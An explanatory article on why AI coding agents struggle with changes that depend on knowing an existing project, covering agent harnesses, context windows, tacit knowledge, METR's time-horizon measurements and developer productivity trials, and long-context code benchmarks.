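# Why language models struggle with work that depends on knowing an existing project

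## What does a coding agent know about a project when it starts work?

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write and change software. Someone describes a change in ordinary language, and the agent looks for the relevant code, edits it, runs it and reports back. Companies have adopted these agents quickly. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that its agent, Claude Code, wrote more than 80% of the code the company was adding to its software as of May 2026 (cited in Lyu, Williams and colleagues, *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, 2026, a study of people who build such tools).

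A coding agent has the easiest time when the request contains everything that matters, but this is seldom true of work on existing software. Much of the software people rely on is years old, and changing it well requires knowing how its parts fit together, what its owners have tried before, and who depends on it and how. A newly started agent has very little of this project context, meaning everything a person needs to know about a particular project to change it well, whether it is in the code, in some other record or only in somebody's memory.

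### The project and its people

Programmers write software as text, called source code, and spread it over many files. A repository holds a project's files and the recorded history of changes to them. Each entry in that history shows which lines changed, when, and who changed them, usually with a short message from the author. A dozen files may use a calculation in another file, so an edit to one file can break others. When a change breaks something that used to work, programmers call it a regression. To catch regressions they write tests, small programs that run a piece of the software and compare the result with the answer they expect, but a test checks only what its author thought to check.

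On most shared projects, a programmer or agent proposes a change to the main version of the repository by opening a pull request. A maintainer, someone responsible for the project over time, reviews the pull request and then merges or rejects it. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes the review as a discussion with comments on specific lines, which leaves a history of what changed and why. Those comments are stored on GitHub's website, where many projects keep their repositories, and not in the project's files.

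A hypothetical company sells billing software to other businesses. Its program rounds each line of an invoice to the nearest cent and then adds them up. A manager asks an agent to make the program add the exact amounts first and round only the total. For three lines of $1.004 each, the old method gives $3.00 and the new one gives $3.01.

The one-sentence request leaves out most of what a good change depends on. The work touches four files: one calculates the total, one lays out the printed invoice and has its own copy of the calculation, one sends figures to the accounting system, and one holds the tests. Two years ago, in a comment on a pull request about refunds, a maintainer wrote that invoices already sent must keep their old totals, because customers have paid them and filed them with their tax papers. One customer, a wholesaler, also runs a program that adds up the printed lines and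 rejects any invoice whose total does not match. Under the new method, an invoice could show three lines of $1.00 and a total of $3.01, which the program would reject. An engineer named Ines sorted out a similar rejection by telephone three years ago, but she never wrote it down and nobody else remembers it.

### The model and the harness

A coding agent is built around a model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces more text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing and code. Training sets the weights, the numbers that hold what the model knows before it reads anything. These weights let the model write in dozens of programming languages and recognise a rounding function. They may also hold traces of famous public projects, but they hold nothing about a private billing program that was never in the training data. Most real development work needs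 project-specific knowledge that the weights lack, according to *PRAXIS* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

Everything else has to reach the model as text while it works. A model reads and writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Its context window is the most text, in tokens, that it can take into account at once. Current Claude models have a window of a million tokens, according to Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, though models use some parts of such a long text better than others.

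A model alone can only produce text. An agent is a model working in a loop through a harness, the software that supplies its tools, instructions and stored notes. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the instructions and the person's request into one text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model replies either with a message to the person, which hands control back, or with a request for a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness runs the requested tool, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole text to the model again. This can repeat hundreds of times. As of January 2026, Codex sent the full conversation each round because the harness did not rely on OpenAI's servers to store the previous one.

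### From request to finished change

A session is one continuous run of an agent, and each new session begins with an empty context window. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, from May 2026, follows a sample session in which Claude Code repairs a login fault, with representative token counts. Before the person types anything, the harness has already loaded about 7,850 tokens, more than half of which are Anthropic's general instructions. Only two items contain much information about the project. One is a file of conventions and commands written by the people who work on it (1,800 tokens), and the other is the agent's notes from earlier sessions (680 tokens). The request adds 45 tokens. The agent then reads four files, which add 6,900 tokens, and searches the repository for a name that occurs in them. It explains the fault, edits two files, runs the tests and writes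 a summary. The window now holds a little under 20,000 tokens, about a third of which are source code that the agent had to find.

The agent would handle the invoice request in much the same way. The instruction file gives the command for running the tests and contains nothing about rounding. The agent searches for the word "round", opens the file that calculates the total, and follows the names in it to the accounting export. The same search finds the second copy of the sum in the printing code. The agent edits all three files and runs the tests. One fails because it still expects $3.00. A failing test can mean a regression or an outdated expectation. It is clear from the request that this expectation is outdated, so the agent changes it to $3.01. Every test then passes, and the agent opens a pull request and reports that the work is done.

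When a session ends, the edited files remain, but the agent loses most of the understanding behind them. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, each new session starts without the conversation from earlier ones, although a person can reopen an old session and the harness can store notes for the next. In a long session, the agent loses some detail sooner through compaction, in which the harness replaces the earlier part of the session with a summary when the context window fills up.

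### Code, other records and memory

The agent in this story found the four files but missed the maintainer's rule and the wholesaler. Whether it found a piece of project context depended on where that context was.

An agent learns what is in the four files by searching, opening and running the code. People start there too. LaToza, Venolia and DeLine (2006), in *Maintaining Mental Models*, surveyed developers at Microsoft, who spent 42% of their code-understanding time reading the source itself and another 20% watching it run in a debugger. Code is the best evidence of what a program does, but much poorer evidence of why it does it. In the same study, 66% of developers called understanding the rationale behind a piece of code a serious problem, the highest share for any of the 19 problems listed.

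The maintainer's comment is part of the context that people have recorded outside the current code. This context includes the history of changes, issues (reports of faults and requests for features), review comments, chat messages, design documents, and the logs that running systems produce. An agent can obtain all of these if the harness gives it access. The history comes with the repository, and the agent can query it with the commands a programmer would use. Somebody has to set up a connection to the rest. Anthropic lists the chat service Slack, the issue tracker Jira, and databases among the services Claude Code can connect to.

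Lopopolo (2026) writes in *Harness engineering* that whatever an agent cannot reach while it runs "effectively doesn't exist" for it, including chat threads and shared documents. He describes a small team at OpenAI that built a product without writing any code by hand. Once the team gave its agents access to the program's logs and performance measurements, the agents could handle requests such as making the service start in under 800 milliseconds.

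For the invoice, an agent connected to GitHub could find the comment by searching old pull requests for "rounding", but something has to prompt that search. The code runs, the tests pass, and nothing in the four files points to an old discussion of refunds. An agent instructed to check past reviews would probably find the rule, but without that instruction it might well never look.

Ines's telephone call left no record anywhere. People usually call such knowledge tacit, after the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell". *Hivemind* (2026), a paper on sharing knowledge inside organisations, lists the reasons for design decisions and the memory of past failures among its examples. Rejected designs are a typical case. The billing company may have tried rounding only the total before and given it up after a month. The code would show the method the company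 chose but not the reasons for choosing it.

LaToza and his colleagues saw how this knowledge stays unwritten. A developer who could not work out the reason for some code went and asked a colleague, often a long-serving one whom the researchers call the team historian. The developer almost never wrote the answer down, because adding a comment was a nuisance and some felt that their new understanding was not authoritative enough to record. These findings are twenty years old and come from one company, but *Rasoi* (2026), a study of diagrams for reviewing agents' changes, again describes teams in which a few people carry the "big picture" of the code in their heads.

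Some of this knowledge could easily be written down. One sentence from Ines would cover the wholesaler. The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur thought that some of it never could be. *Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) describes a group of programmers who set out to extend a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a machine. They had the complete annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and advice from the original developers. They still repeatedly proposed additions that ignored what the existing structure already offered and would have destroyed its simplicity. The original developers saw this instantly. Naur concluded that the people who build a program hold a "theory" of it. They can explain how each part relates to the outside world, why it is as it is, and how a new demand would best fit in. He held that this last judgement rests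 on a sense of similarity that no set of rules can express. A few cases are limited evidence for such a broad claim. By Naur's own account, the facilities that the second group overlooked were "discussed at length" in the documentation, so the explanation could also be that the newcomers had the information and failed to use it.

An agent can get unwritten context only from a person. One practitioner interviewed by Lyu and colleagues said that he or she could ask a developer why some code looked as it did, "but the model has no way to ask". That isn't literally true of every agent, since Claude Code has a tool for asking its user questions. But the user here is the manager, who has never heard of the wholesaler's program. The agent would have to ask Ines, and nothing it can read connects her with rounding. Some teams in the study have their agents pause when they lack necessary knowledge,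 so that a developer can find the colleague who has it, but this helps only when the agent detects that knowledge is missing.

### Missing, unused and lost information

Suppose the maintainers merge the change. The wholesaler's program starts rejecting invoices, and another customer reopens an old invoice and finds it a cent higher than what they paid. These two errors can have quite different causes, even though both look like the work of an agent that doesn't understand the project.

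In the wholesaler example, the agent never had the information it needed. A more capable model might guess that someone checks the sum of the lines and ask about it, but it could not find the answer by reading more files.

Even if the agent's search had brought the maintainer's comment into its context window, the agent might have failed to use it and applied the new rounding to every invoice, including the old one. Jiang and colleagues describe a similar real failure. They asked an agent to write the function that sets up a system for searching documents and answering questions about them. Its code ran without error but failed every test, because it broke two rules that the project followed without stating them anywhere. One was that stored passages must go through the same text template as users' questions, or the two will not match properly. The other was that the function must register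 its link to the language model in a shared directory, where other parts of the program look for it. If they find nothing there, they silently fall back on a default model. The agent's written reasoning gave no sign that it had noticed anything was missing.

Jiang and colleagues attribute this to tacit knowledge, which they say exists only in developers' minds. But their own evidence suggests that at least some of what the agent needed was in the repository, and that the agent failed to piece it together. The agent could open every file, including the code that applied the template to questions. Their proposed remedy also recovers such rules from the code, by having an agent rewrite existing functions and compare its results with the originals.

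An agent can also use information and then lose it. For example, it might read the maintainer's comment, write the calculation so that old invoices keep their totals, and hours later remove the exception while tidying the printing code because it has lost track of the reason for it. *StateHarness* (Zou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that lose track of an earlier finding as the record of their work grows, or forget a file that they had marked for checking. Compaction can cause this, since a summary may leave out instructions from early in the session. Storing the finding outside the conversation guards against that, but Zou and colleagues add that an agent may still fail to consult the right record at the right moment, leaving the information available but unused.

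A failed test looks the same in all these cases. The session transcript is more useful because it shows whether the fact ever entered the context window and whether the agent's edits ever reflected it. Researchers can also supply the missing information and run the task again. When Jiang and colleagues gave their agent the source code of every component its tasks depended on, it did somewhat better but still failed most of the time, so trouble finding that code cannot have been the main cause.

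## How much is knowing a project worth?

Even skilled programmers often need weeks in a new job before they contribute much. We can measure what project context is worth by timing someone who has it and someone who doesn't on the same task. An appendix to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes a small comparison of this kind by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do.

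### Outsiders and maintainers on the same issues

The researchers took five recent issues from one of METR's own repositories and split one in two because it described two separate jobs. Maintainers of the repository did the work and recorded how long it took. Outside contractors, skilled professionals who were new to the code, then tried the same issues. Maintainers graded the results as if they were reviewing pull requests. A grade of 1 meant they could merge the change as it stood, 0.75 meant it had only minor flaws, 0.25 meant it needed corrections before they could merge it, and 0 meant it needed a fundamental rewrite.

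Both times exist for just four of the six jobs.

| Job | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's grade | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a chart-drawing step from crashing over a missing file | 5 min | 81 min | 1 | 16 |
| Correct the weighting in a statistical routine | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 | about 5.5 |
| One half of the split issue (the contractor had a slightly different version) | 5 min | 69 min | 1 | 14 |
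| Write simple comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 | 18.6 |

The four jobs took the maintainers 35 minutes in total and the contractors 356, roughly ten times as long. The lowest ratio understates the contractor's disadvantage, because the contractor spent nearly two hours on the statistics job and still handed in work that the maintainers couldn't merge.

According to Kwa and colleagues, a maintainer who knows the project can save time by guessing the cause of a fault from earlier faults in the same program, going straight to the right file, and judging whether the organisation wants a quick patch or a thorough repair.

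Some of the contractors' delay came from unfamiliar tools and techniques. They often asked questions such as "what is DVC?" (a tool for managing data) and "what is bootstrapping again?" (a statistical method). A language model has that sort of general knowledge in its weights. METR also ran three models from 2024 on these issues, GPT-4o, o1 and a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had this general knowledge but struggled with the larger context of a real codebase. None of their roughly 30 attempts to write comments in ten files succeeded, though this was the simplest job for the maintainers.

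The contractors' times predicted fairly well which issues the models could solve, but the maintainers' times were a poor guide. An issue that took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor an hour and a half was about as hard for the models as other jobs of an hour and a half. This slim evidence suggests that an agent starting work on a project resembles a competent developer who is new to it.

The four pairs of times also fit a roughly constant difference, as well as "ten times as long". The contractor took between 64 and 93 minutes longer than the maintainer on every job, whether the maintainer needed 5 minutes or 20. That could be a fixed overhead of an hour or so for learning the code and setting up the tools. METR staff saw a similar overhead when they watched recordings of 50 contractor attempts at other tasks. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, contractors spent between a quarter and three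 quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

Another small check in the same paper also suggests that being new to a project adds a fixed amount of time to a task. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used test for coding agents that consists of real issues from public projects. The people who prepared it estimated how long each fix would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR had contractors try four fixes estimated at under 15 minutes, and they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two fixes estimated at one to four hours took them between two and three hours, which is within the estimate. The added time may therefore be a smaller proportion of a longer job. Six fixes are too few to establish this, especially as the times for engineers who knew the code were estimated and not measured.

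### How METR computes a time horizon

METR measures AI ability by how long tasks take humans, so it matters whether those humans already know the project. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that the model succeeds at 50% of the time.

The benchmark in the 2025 paper had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking which of four files is most likely to contain a password, take a person a few seconds. The longest take up to 30 hours. One eight-hour task is to speed up, by a factor of 30, a program that tests trading strategies on past data.

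For most tasks, METR pays people with relevant skills to do the work and records how long they take. These people have about five years of experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which a single very slow attempt raises less than it would raise an ordinary average. METR runs each agent on each task several times and counts every attempt as a pass or a fail.

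The last step is to fit an S-shaped curve to the passes and fails of each agent:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the agent completes a task, and t is how long the task takes a human. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a probability. Fitting the curve to the agent's record gives the values of h and β. β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the time horizon, the task length at which the agent has a 50% chance of success.

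An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The odds of success vary from task to task, even among tasks of similar length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent running GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For an agent to succeed more often, the tasks have to be much shorter. In the 2025 paper, the task length at which models succeeded 80% of the time was four to six times shorter than their 50% horizon.

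The 2025 paper found that the best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, with OpenAI's o3 reaching about 110 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's figures as of 20 November 2026. Public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the doubling time is about 3.6 months, although models still lag behind people on some tasks that call for judgement (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

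The human times are less reliable for longer tasks because timing people for days is expensive. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, the suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them. In May, it added a warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. If METR's contractors as a group were faster or slower than typical skilled people by about as much as individuals differ from each other, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3, and 27 hours would become about 12 or about 62.

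The formula also assumes that each tenfold increase in the time a task takes a human makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and recomputed the results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but elsewhere it rose nearly as the formula assumes. A model that moves from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one has therefore improved much less than one that moves from 30 minutes to five hours.

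### From an outsider's hours to a maintainer's

Time horizons measure tasks by how long they take people who are new to the work. METR recommends thinking of its two-hour tasks as ones that "someone with low or no prior context", such as a new hire or a freelancer, could do in two hours. It adds that its times probably overstate how long an expert would need for equivalent work in an everyday job.

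Over the four jobs together, the contractors needed ten times as long as a maintainer. If that ratio holds for outsiders in general, an agent with a horizon of 27 hours, measured in an outsider's time, might be able to do a job that takes a maintainer 2.7 hours. That figure would be almost five hours at the lowest of the four ratios and about an hour and a half at the highest.

This calculation shows how much it matters whose hours are counted, but 2.7 hours is not a measurement. METR designed its timed tasks to need as little context as possible, so a maintainer would have hardly any private knowledge to use on them and may not be ten times faster. The ratio also comes from jobs that took maintainers 5 to 20 minutes, and nobody has checked it on jobs a hundred times as long. If an outsider instead needs a fixed 80 extra minutes per job, the average over the four jobs, then 27 hours of an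 outsider's work would equal more than 25 hours of a maintainer's.

A fixed penalty for not knowing the project is probably too small for long jobs in a real project, though. A larger change touches more of the code and gives a newcomer more chances to break a rule that only insiders know, such as the rule that old invoices keep their totals. The right conversion could lie almost anywhere between these two estimates, and must differ from project to project.

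Models might also catch up sooner than human newcomers, because they read faster than any contractor and already know the common tools. The three models that METR tested on its own issues are now two years old, so their trouble with the larger context of a codebase is weak evidence of how a model from late 2026 would do on the same jobs.

Some AI companies now report how long a task their models can handle in the company's own work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared these figures from OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons that he estimated from the models' scores on other tests. At an 80% success rate, his estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Missing context could account for part of the gap. But research inside a company also has vaguer goals than a test and results that are harder to check,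 and his METR-style horizons are extrapolations. The ratios are a reason to doubt that test results carry over directly to a company's daily work, but we can't tell from them how much of the gap project knowledge would close.

### A trial with developers who knew their projects

If a newly started agent is like a competent stranger, it should be of least help to people who know their project very well. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that METR ran with such people between February and June 2025. The 16 developers worked on open-source projects, which publish their code for anyone to read, use and propose changes to. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years and had each made about 1,500 recorded changes. On average, the projects were about ten years old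 and had more than a million lines of code.

Each developer listed real issues they wanted to work on anyway, split larger ones into pieces of two hours or less, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A computer then randomly assigned each issue, with equal odds, to be done either without generative AI or with any AI tools the developer wanted, including none. Most of those who used AI chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. METR paid the developers $150 an hour, and most of them recorded their screens.

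This design avoids a weakness of earlier studies, which counted lines of code or pull requests. An AI tool can raise those counts by writing wordier code or splitting one job into several. Here the developers defined each job before they knew whether they could use AI on it, and METR compared the hours the jobs took, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for.

The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. The confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 2% to 39% longer. The raw averages differed by 34%, but slightly harder tasks had by chance landed in the AI group. The researchers corrected for this using the developers' forecasts from before the coin toss.

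The developers did not notice the slowdown. Beforehand they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had cut it by 20%. METR also asked economists and machine-learning experts for predictions, and they expected cuts of 39% and 38% respectively. The developers predicted fairly well which issues would take longer than others, but they misjudged how AI affected those times. A programmer's impression that an agent saves time is therefore poor evidence unless someone also measures the time.

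### Why the tools slowed them down

In recordings of 74 tasks, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information when they used AI. They spent a larger share writing requests to the AI, waiting for it and checking its output, and were idle somewhat more often.

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear evidence either way for the other nine. They call this part of the study speculative because splitting 246 tasks by circumstance leaves small groups.

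One of the five likely causes is the developers' misplaced optimism, which may have kept them using a tool that slowed them down. Another is that the tools were unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and all of them reported having to modify its code. One developer spent at least an hour using AI to try to solve an issue before discarding everything and doing the work by hand.

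The other three causes have more to do with project context. Developers reported that AI did worse in large, complex repositories like these. It made odd changes in unrelated parts of the code, which they had to find and remove.

The developers' familiarity with the code also seems to have mattered. They had rated many of the issues in advance for how much experience they had with that type of task and how much reference material they would need. AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew well and on those they could do from memory. Some found it valuable on unfamiliar tasks. One developer, using Git hooks (small programs that run automatically when someone records a change) for the first time, thought AI had saved three hours. Another learned from it about a helper function in the project's own tests, so an agent can sometimes point out parts of a repository that its maintainer doesn't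 know about.

The fifth cause is tacit knowledge of the project, which the researchers call implicit repository context. One developer complained that "AI doesn't pick the right location to make the edits" and compared it to a new contributor. Another knew what data would pass through the code, and so knew that a certain line had to stay to handle an odd case from an older version. The model had no information about the data, and the developer found this sort of thing very hard to explain to it. The wholesaler in the invoice example is a similar odd case.

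Several other explanations for the slowdown were weak. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but those with experience were slowed down about as much as those without. There was also no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Cheating was rare, and different ways of calculating the result gave similar answers. It is unclear whether developers did extra work because AI made it easy. With AI, they wrote 47% more code relative to the forecast length of the task, but that difference could be due to chance.

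One of the 16 developers has published an account of the trial. He or she is the only active maintainer of jsdom, which reimplements most of a web browser's inner workings in JavaScript, and did 19 tasks for the trial on weekends in March and April 2025. The agent was surprisingly bad at following the project's conventions. When asked for new tests, it ignored conventions that appeared many times in neighbouring files, such as putting a link to the relevant issue at the top of each test. The maintainer rewrote the instructions until three or four tests in a row needed no correction, but after a while the agent would start making mistakes again and the maintainer had to start a new session.

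The agent could open the files that contained these conventions, but it failed to use them. The same maintainer also had a problem unrelated to the project's private knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept adding a constant that the current web standard leaves out. Better access to the project would not have prevented this, because the mistake came from older parts of the standard, which have similar constants.

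Without AI, by contrast, the maintainer wrote code in a project they already knew well. This familiarity is probably the best clue to the result. Someone who already knows where a change belongs and what it must not break has little left to do but type the code. To give the job to an agent, that person must first put the knowledge into words and then check whether the agent followed it.

METR's trial doesn't show how much of the 19% slowdown comes from this, because it had no comparison group of developers who worked on the same issues without knowing the code. Becker and colleagues also warn against applying the result to other settings. They consider it compatible with AI saving a lot of time on new, small projects and in codebases the developer doesn't know.

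### The 2026 follow-up

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code and Codex were coming into wide use. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones took part, and the experiment covered more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. The basic procedure was the same, with a coin toss for each task, but METR now paid $50 an hour. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (METR, 2026) gives the results and METR's reasons for distrusting them.

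| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 (16 developers) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning developers (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A negative number means that tasks took less time, though METR's phrase "a speedup of -18%" could be misread as a slowdown. For the returning developers, a 100-minute job took an estimated 82 minutes with AI, with an interval of 62 to 109 minutes. Both intervals in the follow-up include zero, so neither result alone rules out that AI made no difference. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), an April blog post, objects to claims that the follow-up had established an 18% boost.

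METR considers the data unreliable mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part for this reason, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had left out tasks they didn't want to risk having to do by hand. One participant avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

Withholding the tasks that AI speeds up most from an experiment can hide most of AI's benefit. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI cuts the time for each by 10%. A tenth task takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. Over all ten tasks, AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 18.2, or by 52%. If the developer withholds the tenth, the measured saving is 10%.

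Some developers were also less likely to finish a task if the coin toss ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Some worked on something else while an agent was running and had trouble saying how long the first task had taken. The lower pay may have put people off. METR concludes that its figures probably understate the benefit of AI and that developers were likely getting more help from it in early 2026 than a year before. It bases this partly on conversations with participants, although its first trial had shown how badly developers can misjudge the effect. It calls the new data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

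Still, the estimate for the returning developers swung from a loss of time to a gain, even though they had not forgotten their projects in the meantime. Better models and agents are the most likely reason, although the ten who came back may not have been typical of the 16. The 2025 slowdown therefore depended on what the tools available that spring could do with the context they had, and on how much work it took to correct them, rather than being a fixed effect of missing project context.

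The new developers seemed to gain less from AI than the returning developers did, even though they came from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and less mature, where an outsider should have less to learn. This doesn't support a simple theory that AI helps most where there is least to know. But the difference may mean nothing, because the intervals overlap heavily and the missing tasks badly distort the results for both groups.

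METR has proposed several ways around these problems, including shorter experiments, better pay, and tasks chosen by the researchers. It could also randomly assign each developer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. That would make it harder for developers to hold back individual tasks, but even fewer enthusiasts would sign up if they might have to spend the whole experiment without AI. As of early December 2026, no later trial seems to have replaced the follow-up, whose participants used agents that are now about a year old.

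## Why can a model not simply read the whole project?

An agent can't use a file it never opens. Putting every file in the repository into the context window before work begins can solve this for a small project. But much of the software that companies rely on is too big to fit, and even a model that can take in all the text may fail to use the relevant part.

### How much code fits in a context window

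A line of code is roughly ten tokens, though this varies with the programming language and coding style. The projects in METR's 2025 trial averaged about a million lines, or about ten million tokens at that rate.

Two of the strongest public models in December 2026 could each hold about a tenth of such a project. Claude Fable 5.2 has a context window of a million tokens, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a profile by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* gives the window of OpenAI's model as 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input.

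Some estimates assume fewer tokens per line. Salesforce's *Beyond 100K Tokens* equates a million tokens with about 300,000 lines, or about 3.3 tokens a line. Even at that rate, a million lines would fill more than three windows of a million tokens each.

Both estimates cover only the current code. They leave out the lines in the project's history that programmers have since deleted or rewritten, as well as review comments, issues and design documents. In the invoice example, the rule about old invoices was in a review comment, so an agent that had read every current file would still not know it. The context window must also hold instructions, tool output and the agent's own reasoning.

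Filling the context window is also expensive. TrustList reports that OpenAI charges $8 per million input tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra and doubles the price for any request with more than 272,000. Sending 900,000 tokens of code once costs about $14, and the agent must resend the whole conversation each time it uses a tool. OpenAI charges far less for text that it has recently processed and stored, but a hundred further rounds would still add about $72. By comparison, the agent in Anthropic's sample session read four files, totaling 6,900 tokens, to repair a login fault.

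An agent could also read a large project in ten parts and take notes on each, but it would then make the change with its notes in the context window instead of the code. Those notes may leave out a detail from the second part that matters only because of something in the ninth.

### How attention works

A language model writes one token at a time, and to choose the next one it has to connect pieces of text that may be far apart. If line 900 of a file uses the name "total", its meaning may depend on a definition in line 12. The model makes these connections through attention, which lets each token draw on the ones before it.

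For every token, the model calculates three lists of numbers, which engineers call the query, the key and the value. Roughly speaking, the query represents the kind of information that would be useful at that point, the key represents the kind that the token can supply to later ones, and the value holds the information itself. To process a token, the model compares its query with the key of every token so far, which gives each of them a score. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 and mixes the values in those proportions:

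weight of token j = e^(sⱼ) ÷ (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ))

Here sⱼ is the score of token j, and n is the number of tokens so far. The model repeats this in many layers, so later layers can build on what earlier ones have combined.

The work of reading a text grows much faster than its length. For n tokens, a model has n(n + 1)/2 pairs to compare, which is about 50 million pairs for 10,000 tokens and about 500 billion for a million. Developers reduce this work by storing the keys and values of text the model has already processed, which takes up memory, and by designing models that skip some comparisons, which might leave out important ones.

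The formula also suggests why a fact can be in the window and have little effect. The weights add up to 1, so each added token leaves less weight for the others. Suppose one relevant token has a score of 10 and all the others have a score of 0. With 10,000 other tokens, the relevant one gets 69% of the weight. With a million others, it gets about 2%. Real models lose accuracy far more slowly than this, because training can widen the gap between the scores and many layers work together. Still, the longer the text, the more sharply a model must distinguish what it needs from everything else.

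Code makes this harder because so much of it looks alike. A large project may have dozens of functions with the same name, several near-copies of one calculation, and tests that repeat the code they check. Many of these would score high for the same query, though only one may be relevant to the change.

### Accuracy in long texts

In the simplest test of long reading, called the needle in a haystack, a tester hides one sentence in a long, unrelated text and asks the model about it. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025), a Stanford comparison of models with long context windows, reports that early models of this kind failed even this test. It warns that a model that accepts long input does not necessarily handle it well. Later tests require more than finding one sentence. RULER, from 2024, includes tasks in which the model must follow a chain of references or combine facts from many places.

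Two results from that period show how large the gap could be. On RULER, only half of the models with an advertised window of 32,000 tokens or more performed satisfactorily at that length. On LongCodeBench, a 2025 test that uses code, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 29% to 3% as the text grew longer. *LoCoBench* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites both results as the reason for building a larger test.

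The team at the software company Salesforce generated 1,000 artificial projects in ten programming languages and made eight tasks from each, such as tracing a bug, restructuring code across several files or explaining a design. The tasks have four levels of difficulty, from "easy", with 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, to "expert", with 500,000 to a million. For each task, the model received a selection of files in one prompt and answered once. The researchers combined 17 measures into a score between 0 and 5.

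Scores fell from the easy level to the expert level, by more for some models than for others. But the expert tasks were more complex as well as longer, so either difference could explain the decline. *LOCA-bench* (2026) avoids this problem by keeping the task the same and enlarging only the environment, which agents know little about at first and learn about through tools.

A follow-up, *LoCoBench-Agent* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), turned the same 8,000 tasks into work for agents. An agent usually began with only the project's introductory file and a list of file names, including those of the files where the program starts. It then had up to 50 rounds to search, read and edit. The six models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This time comprehension scores hardly changed with length, staying between 0.71 and 0.75 at all four levels, and several models did slightly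 better on the longest tasks.

The scores are a poor guide to whether the agents' changes were right, so they don't show that search solves the problem of length. One of the five parts of the comprehension score, called "execution success rate", multiplies the share of the available tools that the agent used by the share of its tool calls that worked. It doesn't measure whether the finished program runs. An agent that solved a task perfectly with four of the eight tools could get at most 0.5 on this part. Other parts reward consistent naming and valid links between files.

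The projects are also small, ranging from 2,000 to 41,000 lines with a median of 5,800. At ten tokens a line, the largest is 410,000 tokens, which is less than the stated minimum for the expert level and would fit in a current context window. We can therefore infer little from the flat scores about projects with a million lines.

In the logs, some agents searched first and read only the files that looked relevant, while others read widely and then decided what mattered. The selective agents needed 12 or 13 rounds on average, compared with 19 or more for the others, and their comprehension scores were only 1% to 2% lower.

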